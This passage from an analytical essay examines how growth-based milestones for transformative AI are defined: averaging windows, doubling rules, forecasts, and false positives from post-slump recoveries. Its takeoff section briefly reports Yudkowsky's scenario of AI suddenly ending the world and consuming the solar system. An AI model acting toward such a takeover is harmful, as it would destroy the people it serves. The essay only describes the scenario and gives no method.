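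Pritchett and colleagues consider duration as well as magnitude. They first look for breaks in a country's growth trend and require each episode to last at least eight years, so a one-year burst could not be an episode of its own. They found more than 300 breaks in 125 countries but none in the United States between 1950 and 2010. The personal computer and the early internet evidently didn't change US growth enough for long enough to count as a break.

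Fast growth tends to fade. Among countries growing faster than average, an extra percentage point of growth in one ten-year period predicted only about 0.4 of a point of extra growth in the next. A forecaster with no other information should expect a boom to slow down, and a milestone based only on the first few years of a boom will make it seem more permanent than it probably is.

### How long is "sustained"?

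Writers on AI often use a single word to describe how long fast growth must last. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI by a "sustained" rise in productivity growth to three to five times its historical average. The word excludes a jump that disappears the following year, but it doesn't specify a number of years. Hausmann and colleagues use it in two senses in the same paper. Faster growth must be sustained for eight years to count as an acceleration, but they call the acceleration "sustained" only if growth stays above 2% for another ten years.

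How long growth lasts matters a great deal because the threshold is fairly low. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In the United States it has lately grown by about 1% a year, so three to five times the average would be roughly 3–5%. It rose by 3.8% between 2021 and 2022 and fell by 1.1% over the following year, which averages to only 1.3% a year. Without the word "sustained", the rise in 2021–22 could have met the definition of transformative AI, even though hardly anyone credits it to AI.

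Replacing "sustained" with a number requires deciding whether growth must pass the threshold on average or in every year. An average allows for an occasional slow year. Suppose growth over five years is 40%, 40%, 10%, 40% and 40%. Output more than quadruples, and growth averages 33% a year. That would meet a 30% threshold on average, but not in every year, because growth in the third year was only 10%.

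Davidson's ten-year rule is strict because growth must exceed 30% in every year. An economy with explosive trend growth could fail because random variation put one year at 29%. If trend growth were 33% and annual growth varied around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, each year would have a 93% chance of exceeding 30%. The chance that all ten years would do so is 0.93¹⁰, or about one half.

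An average has the opposite weakness, since a few very fast years can carry the slow ones. If k of the n years grow at a rate g and the rest at a normal rate b, average growth is

(1 + g)^(k/n) × (1 + b)^(1 − k/n) − 1

The table uses 30% for the fast years and 3% for the others.

| Number of 30% years | Five-year average | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 10.5% |
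| 5 | 30.0% | 15.7% |

If growth is 3% in four out of five years, a single year at 30% is enough to bring the five-year average above 7%. A test that requires a 7% average would therefore do little to exclude a short burst. If the test required a 30% average, that single year would need growth of 230%. How much persistence an average requires therefore depends on the threshold as well as the window.

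These are compound averages, which give the steady rate that would have produced the same total growth. The simple average, which is the sum of the yearly percentages divided by the number of years, is higher. With one year at 35% and nine at 3%, the simple average is 6.2% and the compound average is 5.8%, so the result of a bet on a ten-year average above 6% could depend on which average the bettors meant. The simple average can also be badly misleading after a slump. If output halves and then doubles, growth is −50% and then 100%, so the simple average is 25% even though output is back where it started.

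### Forecasts over five years

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of economists on this subject, collected forecasts of average growth over five-year periods. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast annualized growth in US real GDP from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, and from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. Annualized growth is a compound average, so it depends only on GDP at the start and end of each period.

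Participants said what they expected overall and what they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
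|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

None of these medians is close to 20 or 30%. The highest, 5.3%, would exceed the average of about 4.1% during the US boom of 1951–1973. For total factor productivity growth, no group's median forecast was above 2.5% a year, even with rapid AI progress. That is less than three times the recent average, which is the lower end of the range that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use.

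A five-year average could include one year of much faster growth. Four years at 3% and one at 15% average 5.3%, so the AI experts' median is compatible with a year about as fast as the one MacAskill and Moll are betting on. With the other four years still at 3%, the economists' 3.5% allows only one year at 5.5%. AI experts also gave a figure that they thought growth had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, and their median answer for 2045–2049 under rapid progress was 9.3%. That average could combine four years at 3% with one at 39%. Most of them were probably imagining steadier growth, but we can't tell from their answers.

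A bigger problem is that participants judged the scenarios by what AI could do by the end of 2030, while the first growth window closes at the beginning of that year. AI could reach the rapid scenario in the summer of 2030, too late to affect the forecast. Even if AI reached it earlier, the slow years at the start would hold the average down. Growth of 2% for three years, 10% in the fourth and 20% in the fifth averages only about 7%, although the economy would be growing faster than ever by the end. The 3.3% in the economists' row is therefore weak evidence of how they think advanced AI would affect growth.

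The 2045–2049 figures avoid that problem but leave a gap of fifteen years. If US output grew by 30% a year from 2034 to 2038 and then returned to normal, the boom would appear in neither window. At least one economist in the survey expected most of AI's effect on the level of output to have occurred by 2050. Someone with that view could forecast ordinary growth for the late 2040s while expecting a boom before then.

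When Karger and colleagues pooled the survey's individual forecasts into a distribution for each group, they capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. Some experts had forecast growth well above the cap, and the pooled distributions don't distinguish a forecast of 12% from one of 40%. The cap doesn't affect the medians in the table.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports somewhat higher numbers, based on forecasts that a standing panel made between 16 June and 7 July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects annualized real growth in advanced economies to reach 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. For emerging and developing economies, the figure is close to 6%, not much different from their growth in the 2000s. The median expert also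 sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth in advanced economies and at least 11% in the others.

"Annualized" growth "in 2050" could mean growth in that year alone or average growth over several years ending then, and the difference is large for the high forecasts. Five years of 10% growth raise output by 61%, compared with 10% for a single year. A forecaster might easily give one such year a one-in-ten chance and five such years a much lower one.

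Metaculus' *Five years after AGI*, a question about the average yearly growth of world real GDP, has the same ambiguity. Its wording could refer to average growth over the five years after AGI or to growth once five years have passed. The median of 25 forecasts was 9.3%, and the middle half ran from 3.4% to 20.4%. If growth builds up gradually after AGI, the first reading should produce a lower number than the second.

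### Averages over ten years

Longer windows are rarer, probably because few people want to wait for them. In Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020), the median forecast from 36 people was December 2052. They put a quarter of the probability before December 2037 and a fifth after 2170. A threshold of 6% is only about double the usual rate of world growth. But if the 2026 panel's medians for rapid progress came true and lasted, world growth would still be just below the threshold, at between 5 and 6%.

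A single year of 30% growth would raise the ten-year average only to 5.4%, so it would take two such years to pass the 6% threshold. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 10%?* (2020) would require three. Its median forecast was June 2072, with a third of the probability after 2170. That median is almost twenty years later than the one for the 6% threshold, although different groups of people answered the two questions.

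The 6% forecast looks very similar to Metaculus' median forecast of January 2055 for the first year in which output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak. Neither event implies the other, since growth could run at 7% for decades without ever reaching 30%, or reach 30% once and fall back. But forecasters who expect growth to keep accelerating would expect both events at around the same time, and the similar dates suggest that many forecasters expect this acceleration.

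### Windows that start in a slump

A rebound can still pass a test based on average growth over several years. If output falls from 100 to 70 and takes five years to return to 100, growth from the low point averages 7.4% a year, more than double the normal rate.

If an economy does nothing but recover its old level over n years, it passes an average threshold θ when the original fall was deeper than

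1 − 1/(1 + θ)ⁿ

For recovery alone to meet a 6% growth threshold, output must first fall by about 6% with a one-year window, 25% with a five-year window and 44% with a ten-year window. A longer window therefore gives some protection against mistaking a recovery for transformative growth. World output could not realistically fall by 44% without a catastrophe, but a single country's output can.

The protection is weaker if the economy returns to its old trend rather than its old level. Suppose output would normally grow by 3% a year, but a disaster leaves it 25% below trend. Starting from a peak of 100, output falls to about 77 instead of rising to 103. If it is back on trend ten years later, it has reached 138. Growth from the low point then averages 6.0% a year, just enough to pass, even though the economy is no larger than it would have been without the disaster.

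Requiring only that output end above its old peak, as Hausmann and colleagues do, would not exclude this case, because 138 is well above 100. Fixing the dates in advance does not guarantee a fair starting point either. A recession in 2044 would lower the starting level and make growth look faster over 2045–2049, the period Karger and colleagues asked about. The risk is greater when the question is when an average first passes the threshold, because every year then starts a new window, and one of those windows will start at the bottom of any slump.

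A better repair is to measure the average from the earlier peak. Let M be the highest output in any year up to and including the start of the window. Output n years later, Y, must satisfy

Y > (1 + θ)ⁿ × M

With a one-year window, this is Erdil and Besiroglu's rule. With a ten-year window and a 6% threshold, output has to exceed 1.79 times its earlier peak. The economy that returned to trend had reached only 1.38 times its peak, or 3.3% growth a year, so it fails. Average growth of 30% over five years would require output to reach 3.7 times its earlier peak.

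## Output must double or reach a multiple of its starting level

Growing at a given average rate for a fixed number of years multiplies output by a set amount. Some researchers specify that multiple directly, usually a doubling.

A doubling requirement is attractive because it combines speed and duration in one test. Davidson's ten-year rule needs both a growth rate and a number of years, and each has to be justified. If output must double within four years, the rule doesn't need to specify how many of those years must be fast. A very fast boom can qualify quickly and a slower one can qualify by lasting longer, as long as growth averages at least 18.9% a year over the four years. The table shows the growth rate needed in the fast years if growth in the other years is 3%.

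| Fast years out of four | Growth needed in each fast year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 19% |

One year of 30% growth followed by three years at 3% raises output to only 1.42 times its starting level (1.3 × 1.03³), although that one year could be enough to win Barnett's bets. With two years at 30% and two at 3%, output reaches 1.79 times its starting level, and with three at 30% and one at 3%, it reaches 2.26 times.

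Requiring output to double rather than triple is still a choice about how long growth must last. Output that triples in six years and four months grows at the same average rate as output that doubles in four years, but for more than two years longer. The main reason for choosing a doubling seems to be that it is easy to picture.

### What Cotra's definition requires

Cotra's four-year figure comes from a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. By her figures, which nostramus quotes, world growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. She assumes transformative AI would bring a similar tenfold rise, to 20–30% a year. She infers that if somebody develops such AI in year Y, the world economy "would more than double by year Y + 4".

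The arithmetic is right, but only just at the lower end, where four years of 20% growth multiply output by 1.2⁴ = 2.07. Four years at 30% multiply it by 2.86. Cotra described faster growth in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. In her version, the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, which is 32% growth a year and would triple output in four years.

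For these figures, Cotra assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. Suppose a company develops AI in 2030 that could raise world growth to 25% a year if used that widely, but licensing rules and slow-moving firms hold growth down to 8%. World output would be only 36% higher by 2034. The AI would still be transformative by Cotra's definition, which is based on the growth AI could produce. GWP data alone therefore can't show whether an AI meets the definition.

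Other writers often treat Cotra's definition as one about growth that actually happens. Davidson describes her transformative AI as AI that "drives" growth of 20–30% a year, and leaves out the condition about use. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* quotes the condition but takes its date from a graph of projected output. Gross world product doubles between 2037 and 2040 on the median path of Roodman's model, so the post dates transformative AI to around 2037. If adoption takes time, AI could meet Cotra's definition years before the doubling begins.

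The growth figures may have had little effect on Cotra's forecast. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, mostly from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and got a median date of about 2050. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* suggests that she would probably have used the same comparisons with a somewhat different definition. If so, requiring a doubling in six years instead of four would hardly have changed her date.

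In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone that doesn't mention growth rates. It is reached when a population of AI systems could keep itself running and make more copies indefinitely if every human died. This can happen only if companies have put AI to work in chip factories, power plants and mines. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, whereas her 2020 definition took deployment for granted.

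### Christiano's two doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used doublings to define a slow takeoff in his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In his definition, it is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

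His "slow" takeoff would still feel very fast to most people. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

The word "complete" matters because a year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year period in which it also doubles. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years, from 100 to 109, and then jumps to 220 in the fourth. It has more than doubled in four years, but only because of the final year. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow only if the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts, so this one is fast. If output instead goes from 100 to 110, 130, 165 and 205 over four years, and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is slow.

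The test depends on which of two doublings comes first, and doesn't by itself define transformative AI. A takeoff of either kind leads to a year of 100% growth, far above the thresholds in the bets. Someone who wants a milestone has to use one of the two doublings alone.

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's test, and its 221 forecasters put the chance of a slow takeoff at 57%, with an interquartile range of 40 to 65%. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) uses longer intervals and has a similar forecast of 61% from 45 people.

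WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (2020) has a four-year doubling of world output as its only criterion. The community forecast is 43%, from 92 forecasters. An earlier Metaculus figure was 34%, from 91 forecasters, so most of the rise presumably came from people who changed their minds. A doubling that takes the full four years has to begin by about 2046 to count.

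The 43% forecast for a four-year doubling and the 57% forecast for Christiano's test are inconsistent if both questions run until 2050, as their scheduled resolution dates suggest. The test requires a four-year doubling that comes before any one-year doubling, so it can't be more likely than a four-year doubling alone. Many forecasters probably read the test as asking whether, if output ever doubles in a year, it will have doubled over four years first. That reading leaves out futures in which growth never takes off, so the 57% would be a forecast of how gradual a takeoff would be rather than how likely one is.

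### Has output ever skipped a slower doubling?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. It scaled Christiano's test to the much slower growth of the past. Under the scaled test, before world output doubles in n years, it should have completed a doubling in 4n years or less. For example, a 50-year doubling should follow one that took 200 years or less.

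The gross world product estimates came from Wikipedia, which took most of them from a series by the economist Bradford DeLong that goes back to one million BC. For each date, AI Impacts looked at how long output had taken to double and then searched for the slower doubling before it.

There were two exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, although no earlier doubling on record had taken 24,000 years or less. The record is very sparse that far back, so AI Impacts made a rough calculation. Output had just taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and at that pace the $1.8 billion of growth needed to double it would have taken about 45,000 years. The doubling after 10,000 BC appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000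 BC.

I don't think the check favours either side by much. Christiano's side can point out that no doubling has broken the pattern in the past five thousand years, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution. People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that the arrival of farming did break it, and they think AI will be at least as big a change. Estimates of prehistoric output also involve a lot of guesswork, and data points thousands of years apart can miss faster doublings between them. In May 2020, AI Impacts added a note, which is still in the article, that the spreadsheet behind the check was "temporarily wrong".

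The years after 1300 were nearly another exception. Output doubled in the next 300 years but had not doubled in the previous 1,200. The pattern technically held because a slower doubling had already taken place within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. AI Impacts also set this case apart because output fell between 1100 and 1300. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise discounts the figures around 1350 as an artefact of recovery from disasters.

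The slump made the later doubling easier by lowering its starting level, and it made growth over the previous 1,200 years look slower by lowering the level at which they ended. A collapse just before an AI boom could make a takeoff look fast in the same way.

### Doubling from a low point

If a catastrophe halved output and reconstruction restored it within four years, a rule that requires only a doubling would, read literally, count the recovery. The recovery could even make a fast takeoff count as slow under Christiano's test, if AI later doubled output in a single year without gradual acceleration first.

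Recovery from a smaller slump can't double output on its own, but it can add to a boom that would otherwise fall short of doubling. Suppose output falls from 100 to 80 and then grows by 19% a year for four years, to 160. It has doubled from its low point but is only 60% above its old peak. Without the slump, four years of growth at 12.5% would have brought output to the same level.

The fix is the same as for an average. Output must reach at least twice its highest level in any year up to the start of the four years, so the economy in the example must reach 200. Cotra's definition doesn't have this condition, but it needs the condition less than WilliamKiely's question does. Her four years begin when somebody develops the AI, so a deep slump would cause a problem only if it reached its bottom at about that time. WilliamKiely's question covers any four-year interval before 2050, so the interval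 could start at the bottom of any slump until then.

### Four times the output of 2024

Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, avoided a moving starting point in their bet by choosing a fixed year. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real GWP in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They adjust the payment for consumer prices.

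Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad, so his bet gives him two ways to win. He breaks even if their combined chance is one in six, or about 17%. That figure includes the chance of a catastrophe, so it isn't comparable with the 20% in Caplan's bet with Barnett. The terms don't require AI to be the cause, so he would also win if a nuclear war cut output deeply enough.

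Fourfold growth in twenty years is an average of 7.2% a year (4^(1/20) = 1.072). An economy that grew steadily at that rate would expand by only 32% in four years, far short of doubling. But Karnofsky believes that his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in history, and 7.2% is more than double the world's usual growth rate.

Karnofsky could also win the bet through a much faster, shorter boom. Growth of 3% a year would bring output to 1.81 times its 2024 level by 2044. With three years at 30% and the rest at 3%, output would reach 3.63 times that level, and he would lose. A fourth year at 30% would bring it to 4.58 times, which would be enough for him to win. The order of the years does not affect the final level, but a 30% boom that began in 2042 would be too late if growth had been normal until then.

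A fixed base year prevents later rebounds from counting as growth. If a war cut output by 40% in 2035 and reconstruction then restored it, growth rates would be very high during the recovery, but output would end up no further above its 2024 level than before the war. The slump itself could meet the bet's terms if output fell to half its 2024 level, which would take a 63% drop after ten years of 3% growth.

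Ordinary growth can eventually satisfy a rule that only requires output to reach a multiple of its starting level. At 3% a year, output quadruples in 47 years, so the rule would be useless without a deadline. A rule that requires output to double within a four-year period avoids this problem, because ordinary growth is too slow to meet it, however long it continues.

Caplan is also the judge. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output reached one of the two levels, a lower standard than proof. They want to measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so Caplan has to try to count production that statistical agencies miss. Karnofsky's example is AI systems that build huge amounts of things in outer space for their own purposes, which would count towards the fourfold total even if no human bought, used or benefited from them.

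That makes the bet less vulnerable to bad statistics than one that relies on published GDP, but the outcome depends heavily on the judgment of Caplan, who acknowledges that he is the judge in his own case. If he dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, nobody has to pay, but one of three backup judges he has named will still declare a winner.

### Could gradual progress skip the four-year doubling?

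Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow because, before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that is already useful enough to speed up the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually without producing a four-year doubling. AI output might start as such a small part of the economy that even very rapid growth in it would hardly affect the total. By the time this growth was visible in GDP, AI would be about to overtake the rest of the economy.

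A long reply, evidently by Christiano, works through the simplest case. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% of human output to 300%, because the total rises from two to four times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so world output roughly doubled over those four years. Growth in human output pushes the increase past a doubling.

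The result depends on how fast AI output grows. If AI output multiplies by r each year and human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is 1/(r − 2) of human output. With faster AI growth, the doubling begins earlier, when AI is a smaller share of the economy and has added less to total output. The table uses the same model but lets human output grow by 3% a year.

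| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling begins | World output at that point, compared with four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 194% | 3.1 times |
| 3 times | 97% | 2.2 times |
| 4 times | 49% | 1.7 times |
| 5 times | 32% | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 12% | 1.3 times |

In this model, the dividing line is AI output growing a little more than threefold a year. If it grows tenfold a year, the world economy goes straight from almost ordinary growth to doubling in one year, even though AI output never jumps. The objection is therefore arithmetically correct, and the disagreement is about how quickly AI's contribution will grow in the last few years before it dominates the economy.

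Christiano thought that AI output was already more than tripling each year, but he gave several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the model implies. People and AI may be complements, meaning they produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. AI would then raise output well before it could replace people completely. He also expected shortages of computers and other capital to slow the takeoff, and he thought investment in AI might grow more slowly once it was very large.

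Other effects could make the takeoff faster. If companies put half of their AI labour into improving AI, progress could speed up while AI was still a small part of the economy. The economic return to adding more AI systems could also rise sharply as the systems became more capable.

He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%. Most of that probability was in borderline cases, where a slightly different way of valuing AI research could change whether the takeoff counted as fast. He thought revenue would be the best guide. If AI earned tens of trillions of dollars a year before it became transformative, a slow takeoff was very likely, but if it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the takeoff could be slow or fast.

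The objector accepted that a slow takeoff was plausible if the economic value of AI only doubled each year. Another participant disagreed about complements and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a task that hasn't been sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly but a person still needs a day for the rest, the job takes a day. Partial automation might then add little to output until AI could do everything, and output would accelerate all at once. The participant said that a slow takeoff would seem likely to them if they changed their mind on this point.

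Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes a more radical objection (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly ends the world. If AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling of output, he is willing to argue that no four-year doubling will come first.

Part of his reasoning is that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from doubling the economy. He argues that countries could already raise output a great deal by opening their borders and allowing more housing, but they don't, and he expects them to ban AI from building houses too. He also doubts that a slightly worse version of a technology has to come years earlier or have much effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction came only an hour after one that almost did.

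Christiano replies to the point about adoption that there will be AI systems between today's, which are slow to deploy, and very powerful ones, which will be fast to deploy. Yudkowsky thinks better technology won't remove most of the delay, because governments and companies cause it. In a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a related disagreement about physical technology. On the fast view, AI improves itself through software for months while factories and machines hardly change, and then transforms them within weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't keep accelerating until it has also automated the production of chips and robots, so people outside AI companies would see the effects earlier.

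These objections matter less if the only question is whether AI has become transformative. A single year in which output doubles meets a rule that requires a doubling within four years. Skipping the slower doubling changes the answer to Christiano's question about takeoffs, but it doesn't make the milestone harder to reach. Yudkowsky's scenario is different because nobody would be left to publish the figures. A growth milestone could then miss the most transformative AI imaginable, whether it required one year of fast growth, ten years or a doubling.

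## Do recoveries from recessions, pandemics and wars pass the tests?

Most of the slumps discussed so far have been hypothetical, but real ones show which false positives are likely and which would require a disaster far worse than the Great Depression.

### How deep a slump has to be

As before, regaining a lost fraction d of output within a year takes growth of d/(1 − d). Setting this equal to a threshold g and solving for d gives the shallowest slump from which a full one-year recovery reaches the threshold:

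d = 1 − 1/(1 + g)

| Growth threshold | Fall in output needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 50% |

The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2020) lists 14 global recessions between 1870 and 2020, or about one every eleven years, so a forecasting question that stays open until 2100 will probably span several. Most of the recent ones have been shallow, though. World output per person has fallen in five of the years since 1960, according to World Bank figures in *Constant GDP per capita for the World* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site. The deepest fall was 3.8%, in 2020, and growth of 4% is enough to recover from that.

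Older slumps were much deeper. World output fell by 14.5% between 1930 and 1932 and by 13.8% in 1945–46, according to World Bank figures in The Jakarta Post's *Pandemic drives broadest economic collapse in 150 years* (2020). Recovering these losses in a single year would have taken growth of 17% and 16% respectively, enough to pass a 15% threshold but well short of 30%. World output could rebound by 30% only if it recovered completely within a year from a slump more than one and a half times as deep as the Depression. For bets on 30% growth in world output, the peak condition therefore excludes a very unlikely case. It's more useful at the 15% threshold of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

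A single country's output can fall much further than the world's, but it doesn't always rebound. Ukraine's output fell by 28.8% in 2022. A full recovery the next year would have required 40% growth, but the war continued and the economy grew by only 5.5%.

### The pandemic rebound

World output fell by 2.7% in 2020 and grew by 6.7% in 2021, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Growth in 2021 was about twice the usual rate, but it left output only 3.8% above its previous peak in 2019 (0.973 × 1.067 = 1.038), an average gain of 1.9% a year.

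The 3.8% growth rate is higher than the 2.6% in the comments on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single*, but the rate also depends on how statisticians combine countries. The 3.8% is calculated by weighting countries by what their money can buy at home. The rate is 3.3% at market exchange rates and 1.5% in the World Bank's per-person series. All of these are far below a threshold for transformative growth.

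A question that asked only whether growth would set a record would have been met in 2021 by the recovery from the pandemic. World output per person grew by 5.5% that year, the fastest since the World Bank series began. Leaving out the word "real" would have been an even worse mistake, because the IMF's figure for world output in current dollars rose by 14%, from $86.2 trillion to $98.4 trillion, which is within a point of the tournament's threshold.

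During the pandemic recovery, US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 33.4% in the third quarter of 2020, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the economy kept up the quarter's pace for a full year. The revised annual rates in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* are −28.0% for the second quarter and 34.9% for the third. Output grew by 7.8% during the third quarter itself, but it was still 2% below its level at the end of 2019, which it didn't pass until early 2021.

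Annualized quarterly rates make false positives much more likely. Growth of 30% a year is only 6.8% in a quarter, so an economy that fully recovers in one quarter from a slump of just over 6% reaches a 30% annualized rate. With annual data, the slump has to be 23%.

At least one forecasting question came close to this mistake. Manifold's *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high* copies a Metaculus question that would originally have resolved positively if annualized quarterly growth exceeded 13.4%. An edit in February 2019 changed the criterion to growth of more than 8.7% over a calendar year. Without the edit, the pandemic rebound would have settled the question in 2020. The question describes 8.7%, in 1950, as the record since 1930, but current BEA figures include seven faster years, all between 1934 and 1943.

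Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier is safer, but a rebound still inflates the growth rate. US output in the second quarter of 2021 was 12.4% higher than a year before but only 2.2% above its earlier peak. A bet on 10% growth that used this quarterly comparison and had no peak condition would have paid out that summer. A bet that used calendar years would not have, because output grew about 6% in 2021.

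Economies that depend on tourism had larger swings. Output in the Maldives fell by 32.9% in 2020 and rose by 37.5% in 2021. The 2021 growth would pass a plain 30% test, although output was still 8% below its 2019 level.

Macao, whose economy depends mostly on casinos, grew by 75.3% in 2023, but its output was still about a fifth below its 2019 level. If the IMF's projection of 3% growth in 2026 is right, Macao will also pass the much harder test of doubling its output within four years. Its output will then be slightly more than double its 2022 level but still 8% below its pre-pandemic level.

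### The slow recovery of the 1930s

The Great Depression cut US output by more than a quarter. The table uses annual BEA figures from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* and sets 1929 output at 100.

| Year | Output | Growth over the year before | Growth over the highest earlier year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1930 | 91.5 | −8.5% | −8.5% |
| 1931 | 85.6 | −6.4% | −14.4% |
| 1932 | 74.6 | −12.9% | −25.4% |
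| 1933 | 73.7 | −1.2% | −26.3% |
| 1934 | 81.6 | 10.8% (below 1929) | −18.4% |
| 1935 | 88.9 | 8.9% (below 1929) | −11.1% |
| 1936 | 100.3 | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| 1937 | 105.5 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1938 | 102.0 | −3.3% | −3.3% |
| 1939 | 110.2 | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| 1940 | 119.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

A bet with a plain 10% rule, like the first version of the online bet on US growth, would have paid out in 1934, when output was still 18% below its peak. It would have paid out again in 1936, when almost all of that year's 12.9% growth was recovery. Output per person took longer to recover because the population was growing, and didn't pass its 1929 level until 1939.

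The slump was deep enough for a 36% rebound, but the recovery took three years, so growth in any single year didn't come close to 30%. Spreading a recovery over several years makes it less likely to pass a one-year test but more likely to pass one based on an average. Growth averaged 6.7% a year in the five years after the 1933 low, which would pass a 6% threshold. But output in 1938 was only 2% higher than at its 1929 peak, so growth over those nine years averaged 0.2% a year.

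### Rebuilding after wars

Recovery from a collapse like Kuwait's can also cause false positives at much higher growth thresholds. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and by 1991 Kuwait's output was 56% below its 1989 level. FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Kuwait*, which draws on the Penn World Table, an academic database of national accounts, shows growth of 83% in 1992 and 34% in 1993. In 1992, output was still 20% below its 1989 level.

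A test that measured growth from the low point would have classed this recovery as an extraordinary boom. Output rose to 2.7 times its 1991 level in four years, and growth averaged 22.6% a year over five years. But from 1989 to 1996, growth averaged 2.7% a year.

Kuwait also shows why "previous peak" needs a careful definition. Output had been even higher in 1972, before a long decline, and didn't regain that level until 2002. The choice between a recent peak and an all-time peak matters even more in the World Bank figures on output per person, reproduced in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Kuwait*. They show growth of 51% in 1992 and 31% in 1993. Output per person was already above its 1989 level in 1992, possibly because many foreign workers had left the country. If "previous peak" meant the highest level of the past ten years, 1993 would therefore pass a 30% test, even though output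 per person that year was 57% lower than in 1971.

Comparing output with its all-time peak, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, excludes the rebound, but it also makes the test very hard for Kuwait to pass now. Kuwait's output per person would have to more than triple from its 2025 level to stand 15% above the 1971 peak, so even an AI boom might not count for many years. This isn't a serious problem for the world as a whole, because world output normally sets a new record every year or two.

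The IMF's *Libya-Concluding Statement of the 2012 Staff Visit* (2012) estimated that civil war had cut Libya's GDP by 60% in 2011. After a later mission, the IMF's team leader, Ralph Chami, said that growth in 2012 had "exceeded 100 percent", as reported in Naharnet's *IMF: Libya Tops 100% Growth in 2012*. Taken literally, that figure means Libya met a doubling rule in a single year. But an economy that doubles after a 60% fall is still a fifth smaller than it was before the fall.

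Later estimates of Libya's growth in 2012 are lower. ELIAMEP, a Greek research institute, gives 87%, based on World Bank data. The World Bank's per-person series, in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, now shows a fall of 49% in 2011 and growth of 92% in 2012, which left output per person 2.4% lower than in 2010. A bet on a doubling would have paid out if it was settled on the IMF's early statement, although current figures show growth slightly short of that.

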